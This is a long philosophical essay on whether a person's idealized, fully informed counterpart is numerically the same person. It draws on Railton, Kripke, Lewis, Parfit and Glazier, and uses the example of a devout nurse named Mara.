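# Is your idealized self still you? Personal identity between an actual person and their idealized counterpart

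## What is an idealized counterpart, and why ask whether it is the same person?

An idealized counterpart is an imagined version of a real person, one who knows far more, reasons without error, and perhaps has wider experience or a better character. Philosophers of well-being use idealized counterparts to define what is good for someone. On a *full information account*, a person's good is what she would want, for herself or for the person she actually is, if she were fully informed. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author trace this idea back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and follow it through John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton. They also note that it resembles "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an advanced AI should take its aims from what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

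These proposals give weight to the wishes of an idealized counterpart who does not exist and may differ greatly from the actual person. Whether the two are the same person is partly a question about value and partly one about the metaphysics of persons. It is easier to see why the question matters after seeing why anyone introduced the counterpart.

### From actual desires to informed ones

The simplest desire-based theory holds that something is good for a person if and only if she desires it. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) explains that this approach is attractive because attempts to find a notion of the good independent of desire have mostly failed, so philosophers from Hobbes onward derived what is good from what people want. The problem with the simplest theory is that people sometimes want things by mistake.

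In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams gives the well-known example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. It would be very odd to say that he does, yet if he drinks it, his desire for gin explains his action in just the way that reasons ordinarily explain actions. Williams concludes that the man has no such reason, because a desire gives no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong in thinking that the action would satisfy it. Williams is writing about reasons for action, but the correction also applies to well-being, since drinking the petrol would not be good for the man, whatever he now wants.

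The correction is also very small. When he learns that the bottle holds petrol, he loses his desire if it was to drink *what is in this bottle*, but if it was to drink *gin*, he keeps it and looks for another bottle. Either way he has the same tastes, friends and plans as before, and nobody would doubt that he is the same man.

Richard Brandt, whose 1979 book started much of the later discussion, counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which Loeb (1995) glosses as the fullest possible criticism and correction by facts and logic. Brandt required only that the person have the information available to her. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, regards the move from available to full information as a natural reply to objections that Brandt's limit invites. For example, one could object that if nobody has yet tested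 the bottle, the available information leaves the man wanting his drink.

Shemmer shows how the further requirements pile up:

- The person needs to know about the thing she wants and its consequences. Someone may want a strong drug because she has no idea of its long-term effects.
- She arguably needs to know about the alternatives too, up to all the lives open to her.
- She needs the capacity to understand what she learns, since facts that she cannot take in will not improve her desires.
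- She needs experience. To choose well between two films she would have to know what each would do to her, and only someone who has watched them knows that.
- She needs instrumental rationality, which means roughly that her desires for means fit her ends and her information.

The last changes on this list go beyond correcting a mistake and describe somebody with a different mind. The changes are also not limited to the intellect. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how much discomfort this causes, her informed self would have to empathize with those friends. If the person lacks empathy, fully informing her means giving her an emotional capacity she does not have.

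### Railton's formulation

Someone changed this much will have different needs, so we can't simply ask what the counterpart wants for itself. A person who plans to see a film would benefit from looking up the session times, but as crazy88 and co-author observe, her fully informed version has no wish to look them up because it already knows them. Shemmer describes a wider gap, between an uneducated labourer and an informed self who has learned mathematics and found out what it is like to prove a difficult theorem. The informed self's desire to tackle another hard problem has little bearing on what makes a good life for the labourer.

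Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, deals with this by changing the question the counterpart answers. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of his own body, psychology, circumstances and history and of the laws that govern them. The result is A+, who is asked what he would want A to want, or to pursue, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. The facts about A that A+ would use to answer give A what Railton calls an *objective interest*. Something is non-morally good for A (good for him, as opposed to morally good) if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest of his. Railton puts the idea more loosely as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

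His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which he can't tell by introspection, and milk would make his stomach worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, as well as how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and what would happen if the dehydration continued. So Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear liquids, not milk, if he were in Lonnie's place. It doesn't matter that Lonnie-Plus isn't thirsty himself, because his advice concerns Lonnie.

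Railton does not think that the counterpart's wanting something *makes* it good. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and his situation, and Lonnie-Plus merely picks out an interest that Lonnie has anyway. Railton even suggests that, given a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, one could drop the imaginary individual altogether. Who A+ is therefore matters somewhat less, but it still matters, because the facts that count are the ones A+ would draw on, and another adviser with the same information might draw on others.

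The second detail is Railton's worry, raised in a footnote, that giving someone all this information may disturb his psychology and so alter the interests one was trying to discover. He compares this to how asking people about their preferences tends to shift the preferences they report, and he concludes that claims about a person's interests call for some caution. Railton treats this as a problem of measurement, but it can also be read as a problem about identity. His wording assumes that A *becomes* A+, and that A+ is considering what *he* would want *himself* to want. If the disturbance is large enough, one may doubt whether "he" and "himself" still refer to the same man.

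### Mara and her counterpart

Lonnie's case gives little reason for that doubt, since the advice depends on a fact about dehydration that a pharmacist could have told him. Mara's case is harder. She is a nurse and a devout believer who prays before every shift. Most of her friends belong to her church, and she is thinking of leaving her hospital job for a lower-paid one in a clinic that the church runs. Her idealized counterpart knows all the relevant facts about the clinic, Mara's own mind and body, the history of her religion, and the arguments for and against it. It has reflected on these facts for the equivalent of 1,000 years and no longer believes in the religion.

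The case doesn't settle whether Mara's religion is false. It also doesn't settle whether the counterpart gave it up because of the facts alone, or because of some turn in those 1,000 years of thinking that another equally careful thinker would not have taken.

If the counterpart considered only what it wants for itself, the church clinic would probably have no special appeal. But Railton's question allows more than one answer. The counterpart might still want Mara to want the clinic job, because it knows how much of her happiness comes from working among people who share her faith. Or it might want her to turn the job down, because it now regards the faith as an error and does not want her to give the rest of her working life to it.

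Mara's faith has a different place in her life from the man's belief that his petrol is gin, because many of her purposes depend on her faith and none of his depend on his mistake. In *What makes me the person I am*, Oliver Black describes a person's "defining properties" as the ones she would have to mention in a full answer to the question "Who am I?". One of his examples is being a devout Catholic, which he notes can give someone a reason to go regularly to church.

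### Two senses of "the same person"

The counterpart is obviously a different person in one sense, but in another sense the question is still open. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, uses billiard balls to distinguish the two senses. Two white balls may be exactly alike, which makes them *qualitatively* identical, but they are not *numerically* identical because there are two of them. If one is painted red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to its earlier self, but it is still the same ball.

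People slide between these senses when they talk about each other. Parfit explains that "Since her accident, she is no longer the same person" is consistent because it means that one woman, numerically the same throughout, has changed in character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* adds that the everyday question of whether someone is still the same person arises only if she existed before and exists now. If Mara lost her faith over the next ten years, her friends might well say that she had become a different person, meaning that Mara herself had changed.

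(Black uses "qualitative identity" differently, for the whole set of someone's defining properties. Parfit's sense, exact similarity, is the one that matters here.)

Mara and her counterpart are clearly not qualitatively identical, but they may still be numerically identical. A large difference in quality does not by itself show that there are two people, as the red ball example illustrates, and a close resemblance would not show that there is only one. Theories of personal identity differ on whether a change in someone's mind could ever be so great that the original person no longer exists.

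### Identity, survival and authority

Even a settled answer about numerical identity would leave two further matters undecided, and discussions of idealized selves often run all three together.

The question of *identity* is whether the counterpart is numerically the same person as Mara. Philosophers disagree about what would make them the same person. Many say it is psychological continuity, which is, roughly, overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits. Others say it is the continued life of a body or organism.

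*What matters in survival* is whatever relation gives a person reason for special concern about a later self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case in which surgeons are about to put your brain into another person's head. Whoever wakes up will be in terrible pain unless you or the other person pays a large sum beforehand. If you are both entirely selfish, the natural answer is that whichever of you will be the patient has reason to pay, which implies that identity is what matters. Parfit and some others deny this. They think it could be rational to care about a future person in this way because her mental life continues your own, even if she is strictly someone else. If Mara's counterpart were really going to exist and then suffer for a year, should Mara dread that year as she would dread her own pain, or pity the sufferer as she pities her patients?

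*Authority* is the standing of the counterpart's wishes to settle what Mara should value or do. Being Mara is not enough to have this authority. At four in the morning, at the end of a double shift, Mara may want to quit nursing on the spot, but that doesn't settle whether she should. It is also unclear whether only Mara could have authority over Mara. She takes a pharmacist's word about a dose, although the pharmacist is someone else. But he is giving her evidence about something that is true whatever he wants. Many full information accounts give the counterpart much more authority than this, since they define her good by its wishes. Even on Railton's more guarded version, what the counterpart would want for her determines which facts about her count toward her good.

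Identity, concern and authority are easy to confuse. Shemmer describes the hope behind theories like Railton's that, because the informed self and the actual self are in some sense the same person, the informed self will presumably have some good will toward the actual self, and its preferences will then reveal what is good for her. This reasoning moves from identity to concern and then from concern to authority, and each step needs its own argument.

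If the counterpart is someone else, deferring to it starts to look like deferring to a very well-informed and possibly kind stranger, who has no more claim to decide what is good for Mara than any other clever outsider. Shemmer remarks that when John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn something about John's goals but nothing about the neighbour's good. Norlin gives the example of a person who hates chocolate, who is not obliged to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. Mara could likewise grant that her counterpart has made no mistake of fact or logic and still reply, in a phrase that Shemmer quotes from Rosati, that it is "not really her". This objection is especially awkward for anyone drawn to these theories because they are based on desire. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle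 describes the intuition behind them, which is that the ends by which we judge how well someone's life goes must not be completely alien to her own. A theorist who starts from that intuition but lets an unbelieving stranger decide what is good for Mara seems to bring in just the kind of alien standard that the theory was meant to keep out.

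## Can someone who never exists be the same person as you?

Philosophers who write about personal identity mostly ask what makes someone the same person over time, such as what makes a nurse today the same person as a girl in an old school photograph. Both the nurse and the girl existed. Mara's idealized counterpart has never existed, so if it is Mara at all, it is Mara as she might have been. It presumably never will exist either, since it would have to reflect for 1,000 years on a job at a church clinic.

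People often make claims about what they could have been. Mara, who turned down a place at medical school, may say, "I could have been a doctor." She means that she herself would have been one if she had accepted the place, not just that someone like her could have been. Philosophers often express this with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things might have gone, including the way they actually went. On the simplest reading, Mara's claim is true if she herself exists in some possible world and is a doctor there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transworld Identity* takes its title from the usual name for one individual existing in two worlds.

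Mara can be a nurse as things are and a doctor if things had gone otherwise, just as Parfit's billiard ball can be white on Monday and red on Tuesday after it is repainted. One objection is that identical things share all their properties, and the actual Mara is not a doctor. But by the same reasoning, repainting the ball would turn it into a second ball.

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke warns against confusing what a thing could turn into with what it could have been from the start. For example, asking whether a wooden table could change into ice is different from asking whether a carpenter could have made that very table out of ice. Similarly, Mara might be able to survive losing her body even if she could not have existed without ever having had one.

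Which question an idealization raises depends on how the theorist describes the counterpart. Three descriptions of Mara's are worth keeping apart:

- The *grown* counterpart is what results if Mara starts learning tomorrow and carries on without a break until she knows everything relevant.
- The *specified* counterpart is whoever fits a list: Mara's memories and temperament, full information, faultless reasoning. The theorist gives no account of how anyone came to be like that.
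- The *bodiless* counterpart has the same sort of mind and no human body.

### Kripke on stipulation and origin

Kripke thinks that we describe possible worlds rather than discover them by looking, and that a description can include who is in them. If someone says "Suppose Nixon had lost the election", the loser is Richard Nixon, because he is the man the speaker is talking about. Kripke thinks philosophers made trouble for themselves by picturing a possible world as a foreign country viewed through a telescope. An observer would see only people's qualities, and would need a test for telling which of them was Nixon.

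A theorist can equally say "Suppose Mara knew everything relevant about the clinic" without first checking that the person in the supposition resembles Mara closely enough. This removes one reason for thinking that a merely hypothetical person couldn't be her. But it doesn't show that the supposition is possible, since "Suppose Mara were a prime number" is also about Mara, and she couldn't have been a prime number.

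Kripke's best-known limit on what could have happened to someone concerns where she came from. He asks whether Queen Elizabeth II could have been the daughter of Mr and Mrs Truman. People could conceivably *discover* that she was, but suppose that she really did come from her actual parents. Then, Kripke thinks, a child of the Trumans who somehow became Queen of England would be another woman with many of Elizabeth's properties. He rests this mostly on reflection about how one would describe such cases, and admits that it may not convince people straight away. In a footnote he adds "something like proof", using a table:

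1. A carpenter made table B from a piece of wood, A. There was another piece of wood, C.
2. The carpenter could have made B from A and, at the same time, a second table, D, from C.
3. In that situation there are two tables, so B is not D.
4. Things that are distinct in one possible situation are distinct in all of them.
5. So if the carpenter had made only D, it still would not have been B.

The argument assumes that making one table doesn't affect whether the carpenter could make the other. It also has a gap, since it shows that D is not B but doesn't rule out that another table made from C could have been B. Philosophers have repeatedly tried to close such gaps, and their attempts remain controversial.

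Even if Kripke is right that a person could not have had different origins, the grown counterpart could still be Mara, because it has her parents, her birth and her whole life up to tonight. Kripke remarks that people ordinarily think about what might have happened to something in this way, by keeping history fixed up to a certain time and letting it diverge from there. His principle about origins doesn't limit how far the person's beliefs may diverge after that time.

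It is harder to say whether the specified counterpart is Mara. Kripke contrasts "Suppose Nixon had lost" with "Suppose a man with a dog named Checkers lost", which might or might not be about Nixon. A list of Mara's mental qualities is like the second supposition, since it might or might not describe her. The theorist can add that the list is meant to be true of Mara, but then whoever fits it must also have Mara's origin, so someone with other parents would not be her even if they had every quality on the list.

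Whether the bodiless counterpart could be Mara depends partly on whether it ever had a body. A mind that did not begin as a human does not share Mara's origin, and Kripke suggests that perhaps Nixon could only have been human. But a mind that began as Mara and later lost its body does share her origin. The essential origin of persons does not settle whether she could survive that loss, because that is a question about change over time, like whether a witch could turn the Queen into a swan.

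Cooper argues in *How Might I Have Been?* that nobody can make the origin principle precise enough to be believable for human beings. If the same origin means the same physical particles, a father who had eaten a different burger would have had a different child, because his body made the sperm from his food. If it means the same genetic instructions, defenders of the principle have to explain why DNA with no effect on the person should matter.

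Suppose instead that small differences in origin don't make someone a different person. Then there could be a chain of possible worlds in which each Mara differs from the next by one gene. Identity is transitive, meaning that if X is Y and Y is Z, then X is Z. The Mara at the far end, who shares almost no genes with the actual Mara, would therefore have to be the same person as her. Cooper calls this the problem of tolerance. It makes it hard to say how much a specified counterpart's origin could differ from Mara's. The problem doesn't arise for the grown counterpart, whose origin is exactly the same as Mara's.

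One could respond by dropping the idea that people have essential properties, but this leads to a problem that Roderick Chisholm raised with a puzzle about Adam and Noah. If nothing about either man is essential to him, there seems to be a possible world just like ours except that Noah has lived Adam's life and Adam has lived Noah's. Penelope Mackie accepts such worlds. She also accepts that identities can be "bare", meaning that no other fact about a person explains them. If she is right, two possible people could have exactly the same qualities and both fit everything on Mara's list, even though only one of them is Mara.

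### Lewis on similarity and context

In *Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic* (1968), David Lewis holds that each person exists in only one world, so no one is identical to anyone in another world. On his theory, Mara could have been a doctor because some other world contains a doctor who resembles her closely in important respects, and more closely than anyone else there does. Lewis calls such a person a *counterpart*, whether or not she is idealized. We can call her a *Lewisian counterpart* to distinguish her from Mara's idealized counterpart. The question is then whether Mara's idealized counterpart is also one of her Lewisian counterparts.

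Lewis grants that your counterparts in other possible worlds "are not really you". Kripke finds this bizarre, because Hubert Humphrey, who lost to Nixon, may think that he might have won, but would probably not care at all whether someone else who resembles him wins in another world. This is a little unfair to Lewis. On his theory, it is still Humphrey who might have won, and the other man's victory only makes that true. But the theory also implies that even the man who learns that his gin is petrol is, in the hypothetical case, strictly another individual. If strict non-identity were enough to make a counterpart a stranger, the smallest correction to your beliefs would make your idealized self a stranger. A follower of Lewis therefore has to ask whether the resemblance is close enough, and in which respects.

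Lewis's counterpart relation depends on resemblance, so it lacks some of the logical properties of identity. A series of women in different worlds could start with Mara and end with her idealized counterpart, with each woman knowing one more fact than the one before. Each may be a Lewisian counterpart of the woman before her, even though the last is not a Lewisian counterpart of Mara. Mara also has no Lewisian counterpart in a world where nobody resembles her much. If twins in some world resemble her equally, and more than anyone else there does, both are her Lewisian counterparts.

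Which similarities make someone your counterpart depends on the conversation. Cooper imagines two men whose girlfriends are moving away for a couple of years. Their lives are the same except that Loving Luke cares most about his girlfriend and Ambitious Alan cares most about his career. When Luke plans, he considers changing jobs but never leaving her, so in that context all his Lewisian counterparts stay with her. Alan holds his career fixed and considers splitting up. Cooper concludes that when people plan, their deepest cares are in a loose sense essential to them. Someone judging Luke from outside may look for similarity in body or memories instead, and can truly say that he might have left her.

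If Mara plans as Luke does when she weighs the clinic job, she considers only futures in which she still believes, so her idealized counterpart, an unbeliever, is not one of her Lewisian counterparts. A friend who goes by memories and history will reach the opposite verdict about the grown counterpart. Cooper doesn't claim that cares always fix the options, since people sometimes discover what they love only after giving it up. Mara can also ask herself, in the middle of her planning, "Would I still believe this if I knew more?" To ask it seriously, she has to treat an unbelieving woman as someone she might be. So the counterpart's standing can change within an afternoon, even from Mara's own point of view, and a full information account that uses Lewis's theory has to specify the context.

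Lewis's theory accommodates a counterpart with no history more easily than Kripke's does. The specified counterpart can qualify by resemblance alone in any context where memories and temperament matter most. Cooper discusses an expectant mother who wonders whether her embryo might have a better life if scientists turned it into a white rhino. Cooper can find no resemblance that would make the resulting rhino a Lewisian counterpart of the human being, but she allows that an adult rhino with her own memories implanted in it might be one of hers in some contexts. If a rhino can qualify through its memories, a bodiless mind presumably can too.

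### A person as a human animal

Neither Kripke nor Lewis, in the works just described, gives a full theory of what kind of thing Mara is. According to the organism view, which Eric Olson has defended, she is a living human animal. *Personal Identity Theory*, a bioethics chapter, explains that on this view we begin to exist at or shortly after conception and stop existing when the animal dies. The view fits the ordinary belief that Mara was once a newborn baby and would still exist with severe dementia. If being a person with a life story were essential to her, she would have begun to exist only at the age of three or four.

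A thought experiment poses a problem for the organism view. Surgeons remove Bill's cerebrum, the large outer part of the brain, and replace it with Alfred's. Alfred's old body stays alive without a mind, while the patient in Bill's body has Alfred's apparent memories, values and plans. Many people think that Alfred has moved. On the organism view, he is still in his old body, and the patient who thinks he is Alfred is mistaken. *Personal Identity Theory* offers the reply that in every familiar case a continuing mental life goes along with a continuing animal, so the intuition that Alfred has moved may just overgeneralize from those cases. This reply weakens the objection but is unlikely to persuade someone who feels sure that he would go with his cerebrum.

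For the organism theorist, the grown counterpart is Mara as long as her body stays alive throughout, however much her outlook changes. Her body would therefore have to live for 1,000 years, or her thinking would have to be sped up. The specified counterpart is Mara only if it is the same animal, and a list of mental qualities doesn't settle that. The bodiless counterpart is not Mara, even if her memories and plans continue in it without a gap. Psychological theories, which base identity on the mind, may imply the opposite.

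### Two possible futures, or two people

One might worry that Mara has too many counterparts. Suppose that in one hypothetical future she reads the history of her religion first and loses her faith, and in another she reads the theology first and keeps it. The believer and the unbeliever disagree, so it may seem that they can't both be Mara.

Someone who never exists can be the same person as you, just as Mara the doctor and Mara the nurse can both be Mara. Only one of those futures could come about, and each contains only one Mara. Calling both of them Mara means that one woman could have become either. Disagreement between possible counterparts may be a problem for someone who wants advice from her counterpart, but it doesn't prevent them from being the same person as her.

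The case is different if somebody actually creates the counterpart and leaves Mara alive. Suppose there is only Mara on Monday, and on Tuesday there are two people, the nurse who has gone back to her shift and the new, idealized being. They are two different people, since one can sleep while the other thinks. If both were the same person as Monday's Mara, they would be the same person as each other, which they are not. So at most one of them is Monday's Mara. Philosophers call this the *fission* problem, after cases in which one person seems to split into two.

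When the process copies Mara's mind and leaves her body on the ward, it is natural to say that N is Mara and I is a new person. An even split is harder to judge. When a very early embryo divides into twins, for example, neither twin has a better claim to be the original. If Mara could divide that evenly and one half went on to become idealized, it would be arbitrary to call either half Mara, and contradictory to say that she is both.

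Graeme Forbes uses an oak tree to show how the two kinds of case connect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument with three possible worlds. In the first two, the oak differs from how it actually is, in a different way in each. The third world contains two oaks, one exactly like each of those. Either kind of tree could have been the original on its own, but the two trees in the third world can't both be. If nothing about a tree in itself settles whether it is the original, then at least one of the pair isn't the original, even though it exactly duplicates a tree that is. Forbes avoids this by making the acorn a tree grew from essential to it. An organism theorist has a similar answer for Mara, because a copy of her mind was never the animal on the ward. The problem is harder for someone who thinks that Mara goes wherever her mind goes. He may want to say that she would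 have become I if the process had destroyed her old body, but then whether she is I seems to depend on whether a second woman is still working downstairs.

Lewis can allow Mara two Lewisian counterparts in *another* world. But his 1968 theory includes the rule that nothing is a counterpart of anything else in its own world, so an idealized being created beside Mara would not be her Lewisian counterpart. He later gave up the rule. Even without it, two Lewisian counterparts are two individuals, so at most one of them can be strictly identical with Mara.

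### "I might have been someone else"

Even if the counterpart is someone else, Mara might feel that she could have been that person. Glazier's *Being someone else* collects remarks by philosophers who have felt something similar. Lewis imagined looking at "poor Fred" and being glad not to be him. Thomas Nagel found it arbitrary that he should view the world from Nagel's perspective rather than another person's. Philosophers dispute whether such thoughts describe a real possibility.

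Taken as a claim about identity, the thought cannot be true. The speaker and Fred are two people, and by the principle Kripke applied to the tables, two things could not have been one. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) reports how Kripke explains identities that look accidental, such as that of the inventor of bifocals with the first Postmaster General. It is accidental that one man earned both distinctions, since he could have missed either, but he could not have been a different man.

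Glazier therefore takes "I am Fred" to mean instead, roughly, that I see the world through Fred's eyes. A sceptic may answer that we can only imagine being in Fred's *situation*, with his job and his bad back. Glazier replies with a perfectly symmetrical universe in which you face an exact double. You and your double already have the same qualities and are in the same sort of situation, yet it may still seem that you could have been the one over there. This persuades only people who share that intuition, since anyone else can deny that there is any such further possibility.

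Glazier takes a second difficulty more seriously. Every morning he wakes up as Martin Glazier, and this hardly seems an accident. He responds by distinguishing two senses of "possible". In the first, which he calls *proprial*, he could not have been Fred, because the world as given from his perspective could not have been given from anyone else's. In the second, he could have been Fred, on the principle that no one's perspective is impossible. "I am Fred" is true from Fred's perspective, so it must be possible in this sense. Glazier claims only that the principle has some appeal and rescues the thought that he could have been Fred from absurdity, not that it is obviously true.

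Even if Glazier is right, this does little to connect Mara with her counterpart in particular. The unrestricted principle implies that she might have been anyone with a perspective, including the pharmacist and Fred. Glazier also offers a narrower version for philosophers such as L. A. Paul, who holds that some choices, like becoming a parent, replace one's current self with a new one. This version covers only the people who might result from such a choice. If starting 1,000 years of study counts as such a choice, the narrower version covers the grown counterpart and leaves out Fred, but only because Mara's own choice led to that counterpart.

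## Does psychological continuity extend to a mind with vastly more knowledge and time to think?

Mara's grown counterpart has the right origin to be Mara, but that doesn't guarantee Mara survives what happens to her later. Many philosophers hold that she survives for as long as her psychology continues. To apply their view to someone who spends 1,000 years thinking, we need to know how much of her psychology has to continue, and over what stretch of time.

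### Links and chains

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the best-known definitions. He starts with John Locke's suggestion that memory makes someone the same person over time. Taken strictly, this implies that nobody can forget anything she has done, and Parfit points out that he can't remember putting on his shirt that morning. So he counts other direct links besides memories. One kind holds between an intention and the later act that carries it out, and another holds when someone goes on having the same belief, desire or trait of character. He also allows the links to form chains:

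- *Psychological connectedness* is the holding of particular direct links. Two people on different days may have thousands of links between them or only one, so connectedness comes in degrees.
- *Strong connectedness* is the holding of enough direct links. Parfit thinks that nobody could plausibly define "enough" precisely, but he says that there are enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person.
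- *Psychological continuity* is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Identity is transitive, so whatever it consists in must be transitive too. Strong connectedness isn't transitive, because each day Mara has enough links to herself the day before, but tonight she has far too few to the girl in the school photograph. Continuity is transitive, at least in one direction of time, because a chain from the girl to the student and another from the student to the nurse form a single chain from the girl to the nurse. This is why Parfit says a follower of Locke should appeal to continuity.

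Parfit's criterion of identity adds two conditions to psychological continuity. Nobody else may be continuous with the original person, which deals with fission, and the continuity must have the right kind of cause. On the *narrow* version, this must be the normal cause. This allows a radical change of character if the person brought it about deliberately, or if it came from growing older or from certain kinds of experience, but not if it was unwanted and came from someone tampering with her brain. On the *wide* version any reliable cause will do, and on the *widest* version any cause will. Parfit prefers the broader versions. His analogy is an artificial eye that gives a blind person the same visual experiences as a natural one, which he thinks is just as good even if we refuse to call it "seeing".

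On the strict version, the method of idealization matters. If Mara comes to disbelieve by reading and thinking for 1,000 years, the cause is of the same sort as an education. If a surgeon writes the same disbelief into her brain while she sleeps, against her wishes, her character hasn't continued in the narrow sense, even though the resulting woman might have exactly the same opinions.

### Losing a tenth at a time

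Suppose Mara's mind consists of 1,000 memories, intentions, beliefs and traits, nearly all of which last through an ordinary day. The threshold for strong connectedness is then about 500. Each day of idealization replaces 10% of the states she has at the time, old and new alike, with new ones.

Each step keeps 900 states out of 1,000, which is well over the threshold, so continuity holds however many steps there are. Mara's original states meanwhile disappear:

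| Steps completed | Original states left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 900 |
| 6 | 531 |
| 7 | 478 |
| 22 | 98 |

Mara is strongly connected to the woman who exists after six steps but not to the woman after seven, who has 48% of Mara's original states. The seventh step is no bigger than the others. The woman who exists after 22 steps has only about 10% of those states. By Parfit's criterion she is still Mara, provided that the steps have the right kind of cause and nobody else is psychologically continuous with Mara.

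The percentages depend on the assumption that every state is equally likely to be lost. In real minds, some states last longer than others. People forget what they had for breakfast within a week but may keep a sense of humour for life. If 300 of Mara's states could not be lost at any step, the number remaining could never fall below 300.

Counting also treats every state as equal. Parfit concedes in a note that there are many ways to count links, and he would give more weight to distinctive ones, which differ from person to person. Mara's memory of how to speak English links her to her counterpart, but it would get less weight because millions of strangers have memories just like it. This helps, but distinctive links aren't always important. Mara shares her faith with a congregation, while perhaps nobody else alive remembers the pattern on her grandmother's curtains, so weighting by distinctiveness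 alone could make the curtains count for more than the faith. We also can't tell by counting links whether some concerns are central enough to set a limit on idealization.

### Why Parfit thinks that identity is not what matters

Parfit denies that if the woman after 22 steps is Mara, then Mara should care about that woman's future exactly as she cares about next week. He thinks a person's identity over time just consists in facts about physical and psychological continuity, with no further fact, such as a soul.

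Parfit illustrates this with a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the original rules don't cover the case, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club. This needn't puzzle anyone who knows what the members did, because "the same club" and "a new club just like it" are two descriptions of the same events. Parfit calls such a question *empty*, and he thinks questions about whether a person still exists can be empty too.

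Suppose Mara is idealized in one jump that keeps 45% of the psychological links that usually hold from one day to the next. If the threshold is half, she doesn't survive by this criterion, but if philosophers had settled on 40%, she would. Their choice wouldn't change any of her memories or plans, so it is hard to see how it could change whether she has reason to dread what happens to the woman who wakes up.

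Several other arguments support the same conclusion. In the most famous, fission leaves you with two equally good successors. Neither is you, yet your relation to each may contain everything that your relation to a single successor would have. *What Matters in Survival* (Savage, 2018) sets out two arguments from Parfit's work that don't need fission. One is that psychological continuity, in the sense of how much of a mind carries on, comes in degrees and identity doesn't, so if continuity is what matters, identity isn't. The other starts from *quasi-memories*, which are just like memories, and feel the same from the inside, except that the experience may have been someone else's. Savage takes quasi-memories and similar states to preserve everything one could rationally want.

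Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, with any cause, and that neither matters more than the other. He argues that continuity alone would not be enough. Suppose that in two days his only memories of experiences will be of things that happen tomorrow. The chain of daily memories will be intact, but he will have lost all memory of his life before tomorrow, which most of us would deeply regret. Someone could also stop loving everyone she now loves without any break in continuity.

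But losing psychological links is not always bad. Parfit imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life. He would then be much less connected to his future self, but he thinks the improvement would more than make up for it. On his view, the value to you of your relation to a future person depends both on how connected you are and on how good *you* think that person's features are.

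The theorist intends every change in idealization as an improvement, but Mara has to judge the changes by what she values now. She may be happy to lose her mistaken ideas about the clinic's finances, but she probably won't see losing her faith as an improvement. Her idealized counterpart's view that it is one doesn't settle whether becoming that counterpart would be good by her current values.

Richard Swinburne, as Parfit reports, claims that continuity has no value in itself, so if there is nothing more to identity, we ought to be indifferent to whether we live or die. Parfit once replied that without memory and intention nobody could think or act. He later thought this was a bad reply, because Swinburne can agree that continuity is valuable *when added to* a deeper fact of identity and still hold that it gives us no reason for concern by itself.

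### Gaining without losing

Each step so far has taken something away from Mara's mind, but most learning doesn't. Mara can find out how the clinic pays its staff without forgetting anyone's birthday. Now suppose that all 1,000 of her original states survive in a counterpart who has 1,000,000. The counterpart has kept 100% of Mara's states, but they make up 0.1% of its mind.

Parfit's definition uses the number of links, not either percentage. That number is 1,000 whether we count from Mara or from the counterpart, and the threshold is based on the number of links in an ordinary human day, whatever the size of either mind. So the counterpart is strongly connected to Mara directly, without any chain.

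Which percentage matters depends on what we want to know. The forward measure is the better guide to what Mara would lose by becoming the counterpart, which here is nothing. The backward measure better reflects how much of the counterpart's thinking comes from her. If the counterpart's wishes for Mara depend on all of its states together, the states that came from her may make very little difference to those wishes.

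Even so, 0.1% is misleading if most of the additions are trivial. A million facts about hospital rotas would hardly dilute anyone's character. A few dozen new loves, fears and ambitions would change the counterpart's wishes much more. To measure Mara's influence, we would need to know which states affect what the counterpart wants, and we can't learn that by counting them.

The assumption that all 1,000 states survive is also questionable. Parfit imagines two people fusing into one. If one admires Palladio and the other admires Giotto, the resulting person can admire both. If one loves Wagner and always votes Socialist, while the other hates Wagner and always votes Conservative, the result is "a tone-deaf floating voter". New information can likewise either add to existing states or disrupt them. Learning the clinic's rota needn't affect Mara's faith, but learning a conclusive argument against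 it, if there is one, would. Since idealization is meant to correct false beliefs, it can leave every existing state intact only in someone who had no false beliefs. Mara's counterpart has lost her faith, and the plans, habits and friendships that depended on it may not have lasted either.

### A thousand years in nine hours

Some idealizations speed up a person's thinking instead of extending her life. If Mara thought a million times faster than she does now, she could do 1,000 years' worth of reflection in about nine hours.

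Parfit's threshold applies to the links that hold over a day, and he was writing about people who think at roughly human speed. If "a day" means 24 hours by the clock, Mara must have enough links between Monday evening and Tuesday evening, with 1,000 years of thought in between. She might easily fail, and then continuity would break overnight. If it means a day's worth of experience, those nine hours contain about 365,000 days, and each can meet the threshold. The second reading is more sensible, because thinking and experience, rather than clock time, wear away memories and plans. It also implies that thinking a million times faster for nine hours has the same effect on psychological continuity as living for 1,000 years at ordinary speed.

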